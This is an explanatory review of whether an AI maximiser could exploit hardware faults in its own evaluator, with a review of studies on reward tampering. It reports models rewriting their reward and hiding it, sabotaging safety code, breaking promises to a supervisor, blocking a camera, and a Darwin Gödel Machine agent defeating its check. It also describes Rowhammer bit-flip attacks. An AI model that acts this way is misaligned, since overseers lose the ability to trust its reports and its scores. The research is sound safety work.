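| One in a quadrillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If a search tries N inputs, each with an independent chance p of being faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty input is roughly p × N while that product is far below 1. In that range, a search ten times as long is about ten times as likely to find one. The chance reaches about 63% when N is 1/p, and it is over 99% at five times that length. One faulty input is enough to decide the outcome because rare but enormous errors dominate the highest scores, as with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

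Nobody in the discussion estimated p. It must be smaller than the rate of hardware faults, since most faults do not produce a high score. A user named Vladimir expected a natural bug to crash the whole system or break something unimportant. If, for example, a fault occurs in one evaluation out of a billion, and one fault in a thousand raises the score without crashing the program, p would be one in a trillion.

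Another reader of chantiel's page thought hardware would account for very little of the total risk. This reader attributed at least 80% of the probability of alignment failure to people not working out how to build an aligned AI, and most of the rest to mistakes in training or coding a correct design. The reader argued that people make fairly reliable hardware but write unreliable software in every field, and that Rowhammer requires someone to put a great deal of intelligent effort into creating exactly the wrong operating conditions.

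In response, chantiel agreed that hardware faults rarely cause an ordinary program to fail, but argued that an AI searching for high scores is much more likely to run into one. An ordinary program may carry on after a fault with a slightly wrong number, but a maximiser tries an enormous number of inputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so it selects for faults that inflate scores.

The formula supports this argument only if p is above zero. If the descriptions that cause faults are bizarre strings that the AI's planner would never generate, a longer search still won't find them. The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the search. But p may rise if the search learns to generate descriptions that resemble its best results so far, or fall to zero if the AI repairs its memory.

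### Whether the AI would repair itself first

Vladimir's first objection was that utility is not reward, and that an agent maximising utility has a reason to keep its utility function intact. Tomasik (2014) makes a similar argument about agents that could fake their own reward signals, but calls it speculative.

Vladimir also accused chantiel of the giant cheesecake fallacy, which is assuming that an AI will do something just because it can. A superintelligence could exploit its hardware, but it would need a motive to do so.

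In chantiel's case, however, the AI needs no motive to cause the fault. The search loop scores the grey roofs when it reaches them on the list, and keeps them because the score it gets back is high.

Vladimir then asked whether the AI would prefer a world in which it keeps using the faulty evaluator or one in which it uses a sound one. The faulty evaluator is wrong only about the description that triggers the fault. The descriptions of these two worlds do not trigger it, so the evaluator scores both correctly. If using the faulty evaluator would lead to grey roofs, worth 0, and using the sound one would lead to wells, worth 90, even an AI with the faulty evaluator would prefer to use the sound one.

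At first chantiel answered that the AI would refuse the repair, because it would lose the chance of a world that scores 999999999. But an AI that has not yet encountered the faulty input does not have that false score, and chantiel later agreed that such an AI would want to correct its evaluator. An AI that has already scored the grey roofs chooses them, because it scores them at 999999999 and a future with a repaired evaluator at 90.

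The disagreement was then about whether the AI would first find the faulty input or the need for repair. Vladimir expected it to have plenty of opportunity to fix its bugs. chantiel pointed out that a more powerful AI would find both the problem and the faulty input sooner.

Suppose that each time the AI scores a plan, it has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the faulty input and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of completing the repair. The probability that the faulty input comes first is about 1/(1 + 100), or 1%. An AI that did both ten times as fast would face the same 1% risk, because the risk depends only on the ratio of the two chances.

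The ratio could be much less favourable than this. A person would think of hardware bugs in general long before finding the exact input that triggers one. But an AI might be very good at finding an input that makes a function return 999999999, and slower to realise that its hardware needs repair. It might also consider an enormous number of worlds before its first action, which would leave it no chance to repair the hardware before the search ended, even if it had thought to.

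If the AI used its evaluator to score a hardware fault that would make it pursue an arbitrary world, the score would be low. But the search does not necessarily use that score to decide where to look. One remedy chantiel suggested is for the AI to pause from time to time and score the likely results of continuing its search in the same direction. If continuing seemed likely to end in a hardware fault, the AI could search elsewhere.

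The example also suggests a consistency test. A brief description, such as "a memory fault leads the AI to paint every roof grey", scores 0, while the detailed description that triggers the fault scores 999999999. Both describe the same future, so an AI that compared the two scores would have evidence of a fault. The planning loop does not compare them, and deciding which descriptions refer to the same future would take extra work.

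An AI that repairs its evaluator might seem to contradict Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals from change. Vladimir answered that damage can make it unclear which part of the machine describes the AI's goals. A repair may restore a part that clearly describes goals, but they might differ from the ones the AI had before the damage. So the AI's desire to repair its evaluator protects the original specification only if something in the machine, such as an undamaged copy, still records it correctly.

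### Three things called "the utility function"

Another reader thought the discussion had mixed up the specification, the implementation, and whatever representation of the function the programmers give to the optimiser (the part of the AI that searches for high scores).

In the example, the specified function gives the grey roofs 0, but the function on the hardware gives them 999999999. The optimiser's behaviour depends on which function it receives. The reader objected that chantiel's design gives the optimiser the function on the hardware, although the designers want the AI to maximise the specified one. On this view, the scenario starts from a design mistake.

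In reply, chantiel said that every planning algorithm they knew of had this mistake. A programmer normally passes the function to the optimiser as code, which the optimiser runs whenever it needs a score, so each score comes from the hardware. An AI could try to choose a safer function to pass on, but it would have to score the candidates with its current evaluator, which might give one of them a false high score too.

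The reader answered that an optimiser of this kind sends inputs to the function and sees only the scores that come back, without analysing the hardware. It also assumes that each score depends on the input alone, but a faulty score also depends on what the hardware has been doing, such as which rows of memory it has just accessed. The optimiser has no information about that history, so it cannot look for conditions that would cause a fault. The reader concluded that a powerful optimiser could search for hardware flaws only if somebody also gave it the hardware design.

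This is a good reason to expect that an ordinary optimiser will not aim at a fault. It could still find one by chance and keep it, with the probability given by the formula above. Scores alone may also be enough to guide a search toward a hardware effect if the effect changes them gradually. In Bird and Layzell's experiment, the search that turned printed tracks into a radio received only the results of its trials.

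A commenter elsewhere on the forum imagined a similar case in a program like AlphaZero, which learns to play board games from the results of its own games. Exploring more positions takes up more memory. When memory runs out, the operating system shuts down other programs, and the freed memory lets the game-playing program judge later positions more accurately and win more often. Training might therefore reinforce a habit of filling the memory early in the game, even though nobody gave the program any information about the operating system. The commenter acknowledged that the learning algorithm might not distinguish this benefit from noise.

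Suppose a fault occurs only when 40 particular bits of a description are all 1. If the score stays normal until every bit is right, the optimiser has nothing to guide it, and random guessing would take 2⁴⁰ attempts on average, or about a trillion. If each correct bit raised the score slightly, the optimiser could set the bits one at a time and find the fault within 40 attempts. A sudden bit flip is more like the first case, which favours the reader's argument. But a fault that becomes gradually more likely as a description strains the memory more would give the optimiser some guidance.

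The reader's argument is also weaker for an AI that understands computers well. Such an AI may have a detailed model of its own machine because its plans depend on that machine. If its designers told it to maximise the number the machine returns, its planner could work out which inputs would make the hardware produce a high score. The same knowledge would help it avoid those inputs if they instead told it to maximise value under the specification. But it is hard to give an AI that instruction without using a physical evaluator somewhere.

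### Scoring a plan more than once

Vladimir suggested remedies that engineers already know how to build, though few systems justify the effort. Redundancy can correct random hardware failures. Programs can contain extra checks and canaries, which are known values placed in memory that reveal corruption if they change unexpectedly. Programmers can also build several copies of the software with different random choices about low-level details, and use them to correct each other's errors.

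The simplest kind of redundancy is to score each plan twice on the same machine. Suppose random faults inflate one evaluation in a trillion. If the faults are independent, the probability that both evaluations of a plan are inflated is 10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻²⁴. A search of a trillion plans would then have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping a plan whose scores were both inflated.

The machine has to use the lower of the two scores, because averaging 999,999,999 and 0 would still give the grey roofs a score of about 500 million.

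Scoring a description twice does not help if the description causes the fault every time. As chantiel noted, any other copy of the evaluator with the same hardware weakness would also return the false score. Repeated scoring may help somewhat when the fault also depends on what the memory was doing beforehand. If a description triggers the fault half the time, and the machine restarts before each of ten evaluations to make them independent, the probability that all ten scores are too high is 1/1,024.

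Differently built copies give more protection because an input that causes an error in one may not cause it in the others. Suppose three copies score every plan, each gives a false high score to one plan in a million, and the machine uses the middle score. That score is then falsely high only if at least two copies err on the same plan. If their faults are independent, this happens for about 3 × 10⁻¹² of plans. A search of a billion plans then has about a 0.3% chance of finding such a plan, compared with almost 100% for a single copy.

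The copies may still share a memory design, a compiler or a power supply. If one input in a billion corrupts all three scores because of something the copies share, the chance that the same search finds such an input goes back up to 63%. Adding more copies with the same weakness would not lower that chance. The part that compares the scores could also fail, though it is much simpler than an evaluator and should be easier to protect.

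An easy way to make copies of a program differ is to change where each one stores its data. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a programmer proposed accepting that bits will flip on current hardware and adding random gaps between a program's variables. A pattern that flips an important bit in one copy would then be likely to hit something else in another. The gaps help less if a fault anywhere in a large area of memory raises the score.

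The cryptographer Bernstein (2022) notes that typical servers, but not typical laptops or smartphones, have error-correcting memory, which can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. He thinks combining it with a mechanism that detects Rowhammer might work, but finds this "awfully difficult to evaluate" because papers keep showing new attacks. He finds it more convincing to leave at least one unused row of memory between programs that must not affect each other. That would protect an evaluator from other programs, but not from its own pattern of memory accesses, which causes the fault in the example.

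Designers could also keep one evaluator out of the search and use it only to check the winning plan. Suppose this evaluator wrongly approves one faulty plan in a million, and its errors are independent of the other evaluators' errors. A faulty winner then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, however long the search was, because the search could not use this evaluator's scores to select plans that fool it. The designers must not let the AI keep submitting plans until one passes, because the chance that at least one faulty plan passes rises to about 0.1% after 1,000 faulty submissions.

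These checks are harder to apply to definitions like Christiano's, which no machine can evaluate exactly. Differently built evaluators would use different approximations, so they would disagree even without any faults. The designers would have to decide how much disagreement to ignore, and a fault that caused less disagreement than that would go unnoticed.

### Proofs about the evaluator

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Vladimir expected an AI to verify its own code, which would remove many ordinary bugs. But in chantiel's example the code is already correct. The proof would assume that memory returns whatever the program last stored there, and the hardware fault breaks that assumption.

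Engineers can extend the proof to the hardware, but only as far as they can describe the hardware's behaviour. The programmer in the mailing-list discussion made this point about MOAT, a defence against Rowhammer that comes with a proof of correctness. The proof does not rule out an unknown pattern of memory accesses that flips bits despite the defence. The programmer found such a pattern disturbingly plausible as manufacturers pack memory cells more tightly.

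Memory makers ran into this problem with an earlier defence, which counts accesses to each row and recharges the neighbouring rows when it detects abuse. *New Rowhammer Technique* (2021) reports that researchers defeated it with less regular access patterns. A proof is therefore most useful for excluding known causes of error, and the designers' estimate of p still depends on how complete their description of the hardware is.

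### Limiting the score

A cap on the score prevents a fault from returning an enormous number, but it may not change which plan wins. Suppose the program replaces any score above 100 with 100. The grey roofs then score 100 instead of 999999999, which is still higher than the wells' score of 90. A bit flip after the program applies the cap can also raise the stored score above 100. In eight bits, 100 is 01100100, and flipping the first bit gives 228.

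The cap does help when the AI is uncertain about outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance of grey roofs now adds only 0.0001 to a plan's expected utility, instead of about 1,000. A tiny chance of reaching the faulty world can therefore no longer make the AI choose a useless plan.

A lower cap could help more if the AI chose at random among the plans that reach it. Suppose the cap is 80, and 999 good plans and one faulty plan all score 80. The AI then has a 0.1% chance of picking the faulty plan. However, it would no longer favor curing a disease over digging wells, since both would score 80. This approach also assumes that the specification gives high scores mostly to good plans, and that the search finds many good plans for every faulty one.

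The program could treat any score above 100 as an error and discard it instead of capping it. The grey roofs would then lose, because no correct evaluation returns 999999999. But a fault can also produce a wrong score within the limit. If a plan is worth 32, or 00100000 in eight bits, flipping one bit can turn its score into 01100000, which is 96. That beats the wells, and the program could discover the error only by scoring the plan again in a way that does not cause the same fault.

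## What measurements of real hardware show

The people who discussed chantiel's example had no figures for hardware faults. Measurements can help with two parts of the argument: how often computers return wrong results without warning, and whether a search guided only by scores can come to depend on physical quirks of its hardware.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

The original study of Rowhammer, by Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014), found that a program had to access a row of DDR3 memory about 139,000 times before the next refresh to flip a bit in a neighbouring row. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that later tests put the figure at about 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for one kind of low-power memory. Manufacturers have since added defences, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean more accidental flips.

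Large AI models mostly run on graphics cards and similar chips. Lin and colleagues were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested, and none on two other cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

They then used four of these bits to damage five programs that recognise images. Flipping a single bit in one weight of a program called ResNet50 reduced the share of pictures it identified correctly from 80.3% to 0.02%. The weights were 16-bit numbers, which store their size in an exponent. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four bits fell on this position and ruined all five programs. The other two fell on less important digits, where a flip changes a weight by about 6% at most, and reduced accuracy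 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per program, where each attempt hit a different weight. With one of the harmful bits, it took an average of eight attempts to destroy nearly all of a program's accuracy.

The flips were also deliberate. Lin and colleagues needed specially written programs to access the memory fast enough and get around a built-in defence. A program that scores plans is unlikely to do this by accident. Error correction was off during the attack. Error correction would have stopped the attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

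Error correction may not be enough to protect graphics cards in future. *GPUThor* (2026) lists four earlier attacks on these cards, one of which used bit flips to take control of the whole system. Error correction could stop all four, but the paper presents a stronger attack that works against cards with error correction turned on.

The fault in chantiel's example has to depend on the plan, but a flipped weight can affect the score of every plan until somebody reloads the model.

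### Processors that miscalculate without warning

A processor can also make calculation errors when its memory works correctly. If a program finishes normally and reports no error but produces wrong output, engineers call this silent data corruption.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) report a few faulty cores (the units on a chip that execute programs) per several thousand machines at Google. They also point out that the faults may be confined to particular parts of a core, so a small change to a program can make it much more or less reliable.

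Facebook, now Meta, tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, as Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) report in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. One of these processors caused files to go missing from a database. A program calculated the size of each file before decompressing it, and one core sometimes returned a size of 0. The program treated these files as empty and never wrote them to the database, and the machine's logs recorded no error.

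Engineers eventually traced the fault to the calculation of powers. The table gives some powers of 1.1, rounded down to whole numbers.

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on the faulty core |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁶⁸ | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |

The core gave the same wrong results every time the engineers repeated the test. This is the kind of fault that chantiel's example depends on, and it arose in ordinary use, without an attacker.

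The false results were too low, so an AI looking for a high score would have passed over the affected plans. But if the AI were trying to minimize the number, it would prefer those plans. Suppose a program searches the exponents from 50 to 80 for the smallest power of 1.1. The right answer is 50, which gives about 117. On the faulty core, 53 and 68 would both give a false 0, so an ordinary search would pick one of them without any information about the hardware.

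*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent figures from Google to estimate that factory tests miss defects in about 5,000 chips per million, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption. That rate varied between 318 and 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and recent generations were not clearly better than older ones.

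Even a faulty chip produces correct results nearly all the time. In Google's tests, the median rate for faulty processors was one wrong output in about 1,200 hours. For faulty AI chips training models, it was one in about 1,100 hours of checking.

These figures allow a crude estimate of how often a machine would score a plan wrongly. A faulty processor that scores a million plans an hour would return a wrong output for about one plan in 1.2 billion. The average rate across all processors, sound and faulty, would be about one in 1.2 trillion. The probability p in chantiel's argument must be lower than this.

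The estimate wrongly assumes that errors are spread evenly over plans. The core at Facebook gave wrong results for certain inputs every time and correct results for others. The average over all processors is also misleading for any particular search, since about 999 in 1,000 chips have no known defect of this kind. An AI that spread its search over thousands of chips would probably use some faulty ones.

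Those chips are hard to find beforehand. On one platform that Google used in large numbers, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective chips. Google sent some of its most interesting faulty chips back to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce the problem in 36% of them.

A program that checks its results for infinity or the special value "not a number" would miss nearly all the silent errors that Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, and only 1.01% of the silent errors produced either value. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so tests with single flips leave out much of what defective hardware does.

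### Silent errors during training

Developers train large language models on thousands of chips for months, so even rare faults have many chances to occur. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Google's later figures, which fit this estimate fairly well, imply that 10,000 AI chips would include about ten faulty ones, which together would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

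Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such errors in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for failing tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines always produced exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from a fault. Because the 15 machines were already known to be faulty, the experiment doesn't show how common faults are.

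Some individual results were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the effect on each training step was much smaller. A step changes the model's weights in a direction called the gradient, and the error was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size, even on the worst machine.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, these small errors still added up, and the weights on the faulty machines gradually drifted away from those on the healthy ones. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, stayed nearly identical on both. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, then its model drifted quickly.

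Ma and colleagues also trained an existing language model further to answer multiple-choice questions. Most models trained on faulty machines did about as well as those trained on healthy ones. Their answers differed from those of models trained on healthy machines no more often than answers differed between models trained on the same examples in different orders. But on a test of everyday reasoning, one model trained on a faulty machine got every question wrong, while the one trained on a healthy machine got 90.8% right. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for it to recover.

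If developers trained a model to predict what people value, similar drift could change what it learns without showing in the training loss. The results suggest that this would usually do little harm but could occasionally ruin the model. Developers would easily notice a drop to zero, but would find it harder to notice if the model still did well on the tests while judging unfamiliar plans differently. The experiment did not look for this kind of change.

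Checksums, which compare a calculation with a short summary of what it should produce, did not detect the errors reliably. Ma and colleagues think repeating calculations may be the best remedy. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) recalculated training steps that appeared harmful, which largely repaired the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

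Where an error occurs also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that artificial errors inserted into two small language models caused lasting damage when they hit the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to. Protecting the most vulnerable calculations kept training close to normal and added only 1.65% to 6.76% to its running time.

All of these experiments measured how faults affect a training run. They did not test whether training could favour behaviour that improves its score by causing faults.

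### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

Some circuits designed by evolutionary search have come to depend on quirks of their hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997; presented at a conference in 1996) describes one such circuit. Thompson let a genetic algorithm configure 100 logic cells in a corner of a chip that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to produce one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated.

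Each design was a string of 1,800 bits. The algorithm loaded 50 designs in turn onto the real chip, played each one ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then bred the next 50 designs from these, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

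Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path to the output in the chip's logical design, but fixing them still made the circuit worse, and in one case it nearly stopped working. Thompson suggests they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he did not establish which.

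The circuit had adapted closely to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he warmed or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The evolved radio that Soares mentions came from a similar experiment in 2002, which Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. The search connected ten transistors through programmable switches to find a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. The circuits that acted as radios scored well without oscillating steadily. A strong output raised the score even if it was only noise, and the radio signals they picked up were steady enough to score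 well during the two milliseconds of measurement.

Some other circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because it gave their current a path to ground. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included the stray electrical effects the researchers expected in the real circuits.

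Both searches had only scores, with no description of the hardware's physics, which is evidence against the claim that a search cannot find what it does not inspect. But the scores had to reward small improvements, which a sudden bit flip would not provide. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. In the oscillator experiment, the search made no useful initial progress until the score also rewarded noise.

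The experiments are weaker evidence about an AI that scores descriptions of worlds. Each candidate in them was a physical circuit, so any quirk of the hardware could directly affect its performance. A description of a world is only data, so a quirk can raise its score only if reading the description makes the evaluator miscalculate. The score for Thompson's circuit was also accurate, because the circuit did tell the tones apart, and the radios did not interfere with the scoring equipment.

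The faulty core at Facebook comes closer to chantiel's example, but nobody there was searching for high scores. Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by running an ordinary search on such a core and scoring the highest-scoring plans again on a healthy machine. If those plans scored much lower on the healthy machine, the search would have selected them because of the errors they caused. Ma and colleagues already had pairs of faulty and healthy machines suited to this comparison, but used them to study training.

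## What trained models do when their scoring can be tampered with

Most research on tampering uses working hardware. Researchers give a model a way to affect its own scoring mechanism and count how often it pursues a higher score instead of the task. The systems studied are game-playing agents and language models scored by game points, test programs or other models, and none of them maximises an explicit formal definition of human values. Their behaviour is good evidence about whether training and search find flaws in an evaluator, but only indirect evidence about how an AI that maximises a definition like Christiano's would behave.

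### Rewards made of movable blocks

In most simulated worlds, the agent cannot tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection. In its three-dimensional world, the distance between two blocks encodes the reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading. The researchers judge the agent by a separate record of the true score.

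The blocks stand for any source of feedback that an agent can influence, including people. For example, a personal assistant might get its user addicted to games, because the user's wishes would then be easier to satisfy and its ratings would go up.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing.

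The remedy has a supervisor score each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be, so the agent only has to maximise the next piece of feedback. It also uses decoupling, in which the agent asks for feedback on one action while taking another, and picks the two independently.

To see why decoupling helps, suppose an agent chooses equally often between collecting an apple, which should score 1, and moving a block, which should score 0. Moving a block adds 10 to the next feedback the agent reads. An ordinary agent gets 1 for collecting and 10 for moving, so it learns to move blocks. With decoupling, the feedback on collecting is 1 half the time and 11 the other half, an average of 6. The feedback on moving is 0 or 10, an average of 5. Collecting therefore averages 1 more than moving, which matches the true difference.

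This works only if tampering raises the feedback on every question equally. If moving a block added 10 only to the feedback on moving blocks, that feedback would average 5 and the feedback on collecting would be 1, so the agent would learn to tamper again.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
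| Approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably how often an agent knocks into them by accident. The two approval rows show results for one learning method. With another method, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

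The tampering detector caught all the tampering by an agent it had not encountered before, but it did surprisingly badly when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalise an agent during training. That agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since optimising against the detector made it less accurate.

Each result is an average of two training runs, and the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The supervisor was a program that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would make mistakes, and an agent might learn to exploit them.

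### From flattery to rewriting the reward

An agent in REALab learns to move blocks because it tries this during training and gets a high reward. A language model might also tamper in a situation it has never encountered, if it has learned to cheat in milder ways elsewhere. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by training a model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, which they left out of training, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward.

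A model that had gone through the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users made reward tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The rate is low, and the researchers had arranged the tasks to encourage this kind of progression. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) consider such problems in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole of it, and would apply to real use. They rated the evidence for reward hacking, meaning high reward for behaviour the designers did not want, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes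 the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The two studies of reward hacking agreed, but nobody had confirmed that tampering of this kind arises under natural conditions. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### Cheating that takes several steps

A supervisor who checks an AI's work one piece at a time may approve every piece and still miss what the pieces do together. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built three settings where this can happen and, in each, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method, which used the same feedback.

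In the first setting, a language model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one reward for correct tests and another for code that passes them, but neither reward depends on whether the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a thorough set of tests it never saw.

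Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful a supervisor expects it to be later, but never for what happens later. Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code that is scored by them. An easy set of tests and a thorough one are both correct and both earn 0.9, but the code earns 1 with the easy tests and 0.6 with the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is 1.9, against 1.5 for the thorough ones. Under MONA, either set of tests earns 0.9, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy. In the experiment, models trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

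In the second setting, which involved loan decisions, the model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance collapsed. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

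The third setting is a small grid based on an example of Armstrong's. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If delivering one box as intended takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9. Blocking the camera and delivering two boxes might take 30 steps, which would earn 1.7. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but one trained with MONA did not.

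The supervisor's approval must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the cheating came back because the model learned to influence the copy's decisions. MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent never learns brilliant strategies that no supervisor would approve in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and MONA would probably have prevented it from learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and they do not recommend it for present ones.

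### Cheating in a company's own training tasks

Researchers had built all of these settings to make cheating possible. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding tasks from the company's real training. They chose tasks they knew a model could exploit, and first trained a model on documents describing how to exploit them.

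The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated nearly every time. A plausible explanation is that, without that instruction, the model learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules.

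The theorems about self-modification concern changes that an agent chooses because its current goal favours them. In this experiment, the training process changed the model, and a flaw in how code was scored affected the model's behaviour outside coding. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers chose tasks that could be exploited and supplied information on how to exploit them.

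Two studies examine tampering and reward in more controlled settings. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let a language model change the program that tested its code, and it rewrote the test so that any code passed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training reliably raised the reward, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

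### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model whose goal is a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its output, will do what its developers want as long as the grader rewards it, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from a model whose goal is to follow its developers' intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

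The experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at an early and a late stage of a training run aimed at capabilities. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

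| Stage of training | Copy that believes the grader rewards finishing | Copy that believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend of varying strength across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. They also found that a model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

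None of the o3 versions had gone through safety training, so the released model may behave differently. Both copies of the early version also broke fewer promises than before because of the documents, probably because the documents mention honesty so often. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognised this as a test. One version of o3 decided to side with users because it thought a grader would reward that.

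### Programs that search for better code

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it can rewrite itself, and such proofs are impossible in practice for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tests each change instead. It begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent edits its own program to make a new agent, which the system scores on a benchmark. The system archives each working agent and picks high-scoring ones more often as starting points for further changes. The language model itself stays the same.

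After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. Many of the changes were sensible, such as better tools for editing files. The best agent also outperformed the first with other language models, so the gain did not depend on one particular model.

In a separate, less successful run, the language model sometimes reported invented results for tests it had not run. Zhang and colleagues let the system try to fix this for 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming problems. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the false reports. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes, but it had defeated the check, against its instructions, without solving the problem.

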